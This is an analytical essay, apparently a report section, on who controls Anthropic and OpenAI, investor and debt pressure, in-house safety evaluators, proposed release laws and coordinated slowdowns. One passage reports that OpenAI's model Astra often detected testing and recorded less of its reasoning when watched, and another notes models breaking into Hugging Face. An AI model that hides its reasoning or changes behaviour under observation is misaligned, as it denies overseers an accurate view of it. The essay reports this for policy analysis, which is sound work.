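### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

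A company can also take investors' money but limit their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders hold it through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Any four of them can therefore outvote all the public shareholders on those matters.

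The founders do not choose most of the board, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, although it could elect directors who would. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

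Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, including some options, worth around $141 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but a founder who keeps the other 20% would lose about $400 million if the share price fell by 10%.

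A foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety decisions.

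Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation gains when the company's value rises. Even a 20% stake would be worth $250 billion at November's valuation, which the foundation can spend on its charitable work. At the time of the conversion, nearly the same people sat on both boards, which made it harder for one to restrain the other.

OpenAI's earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Staff had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without the employees who opposed the decision.

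Protection from shareholders can also remove pressure to be careful. Meta's founder controls most of its votes. The Straits Times reports that the company resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Founder control makes a company safer only if the founders care more about safety than the shareholders do.

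### Investor pressure and unpaid bills

Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) gives some idea of how much investors' votes and expectations matter. Because different kinds of company choose to list their shares, Bernstein compared companies that went public with others that had applied to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they apply, so the study used market movements in the two months after each application to estimate the effect of the listing itself.

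After companies went public, their patents received about 40% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that their own research had become less original. Many of their best inventors left, though the companies also hired new ones and bought technology from outside. Originality fell less at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was harder to remove. This suggests that managers chose safer research partly because they feared losing their jobs, and that control rights like those at Anthropic could reduce this fear.

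But inventors may also have left because they could now sell their shares. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal. Patent citations don't measure safety, either. An AI developer that did less original research might neglect new ways of controlling its models, or might build dangerous abilities more slowly.

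Control rights help much less when the pressure comes from bills. A director elected by the trust doesn't have to please shareholders, but Anthropic must still pay Google and Amazon. If Anthropic's board stopped all new releases in 2027 and revenue stayed at October's level, the company's cushion could cover the shortfall for several years. If the board did the same in late 2030, with the cushion nearly gone, Anthropic could default. Its creditors might then gain more say over the company than the trust or the founders.

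A board that cares only about safety might decide against a pause, because a pause could bankrupt the company, which could then lose its safety researchers and have to sell its models to a less careful rival. Control rights therefore work best when the company also has a financial cushion large enough for the people in control to refuse risky expansion.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The essay gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The plan has three steps:

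1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but can't veto them, and METR can object to the redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

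Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

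Anthropic and Amodei compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

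Inspectors with too little authority, like the thrift examiners of the 1980s, can find a problem and still fail to stop it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes a similar weakness at OpenAI. OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

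The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended some of this checking to more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for fixing the problems found.

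The accord is a useful addition because it covers Google and Meta, whose incidents show that steady profits do not prevent mistakes. But it is voluntary and only one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company could pick an easy one. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord does not require developers to slow down, keep more cash or sign smaller contracts.

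### Conditions that bind before release

A company under financial pressure can ignore a voluntary promise, as the history of Anthropic's scaling policy suggests. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A legal condition on release would remove this choice, because managers couldn't sell a model that had failed its test even if they were desperate for revenue.

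Amodei asked for such laws in November. The proposals listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) include independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

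The wait would apply only to research, so a developer could still earn money from the new model. The wait would therefore cost less than a delayed release, at least until the next model was due. A failed safety test would cost much more, because the developer would have to keep paying for chips it had ordered to serve that model's customers.

Strict rules could further weaken a struggling developer. Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows that a minimum safety standard increases spending on safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Before leaving, such a developer may cut safety work that the law does not measure. The higher injury rates at companies that were short of cash suggest that this danger is real.

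Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that regulating leading developers would let large companies with many lawyers write the rules and keep others out. He also says that Amodei's plan does nothing to restrain the officials who would enforce it, Freedom Bunker reports. Le Pogam works in the industry and may have his own reasons to dislike regulation, but Anthropic could pay for months of testing more easily than a small rival could. A rule that applied only above a certain level of ability would spare most small companies, but it would still cover one that was about to catch up with the leaders.

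Some politicians think such rules are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would prevent the harm more reliably if governments could enforce it everywhere, but companies that signed contracts expecting ever more powerful models would still owe the money.

### A slowdown shared by rivals

A developer that slows down while its rivals don't loses customers as well as time. While Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model, Google released four new ones between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If every developer has to slow down at once, none loses customers to a faster rival. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

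But each developer still has to pay for its chips. Suppose two developers each have revenue of 100, variable costs of 30% of revenue and cash of 50. Each owes 140 next year.

| | Revenue next year | Left after variable costs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| Both slow down | 130 | 91 | 49 |
| One slows down alone | 80 | 56 | 84 |

A developer that slows down alone runs out of money. If both agree to slow down, each survives the year with 1 left in cash. The agreement removes the 35 of the shortfall that came from competition, but not the 49 that comes from the contracts. If payments rise again the following year, both developers will probably need new money or permission to speed up.

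Developers could recover part of the 49 by moving chips from training to serving customers. Anthropic spends only a minority of its computing budget on serving customers, so a limit on training would free many chips for that use. This would help only if enough customers wanted today's models.

Contracts could also postpone developers' payments whenever a government ordered a slowdown. Developers could then obey without going bankrupt, but suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave would lose income they need to repay their own debts. Those suppliers and their lenders would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the order.

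A shared slowdown is also hard to arrange. Competitors who agree to limit output may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the American companies could lose their lead in a longer slowdown that left China out. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favours tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips for this reason. Such limits might preserve the lead for longer, but would also make it harder to persuade China to join the slowdown.
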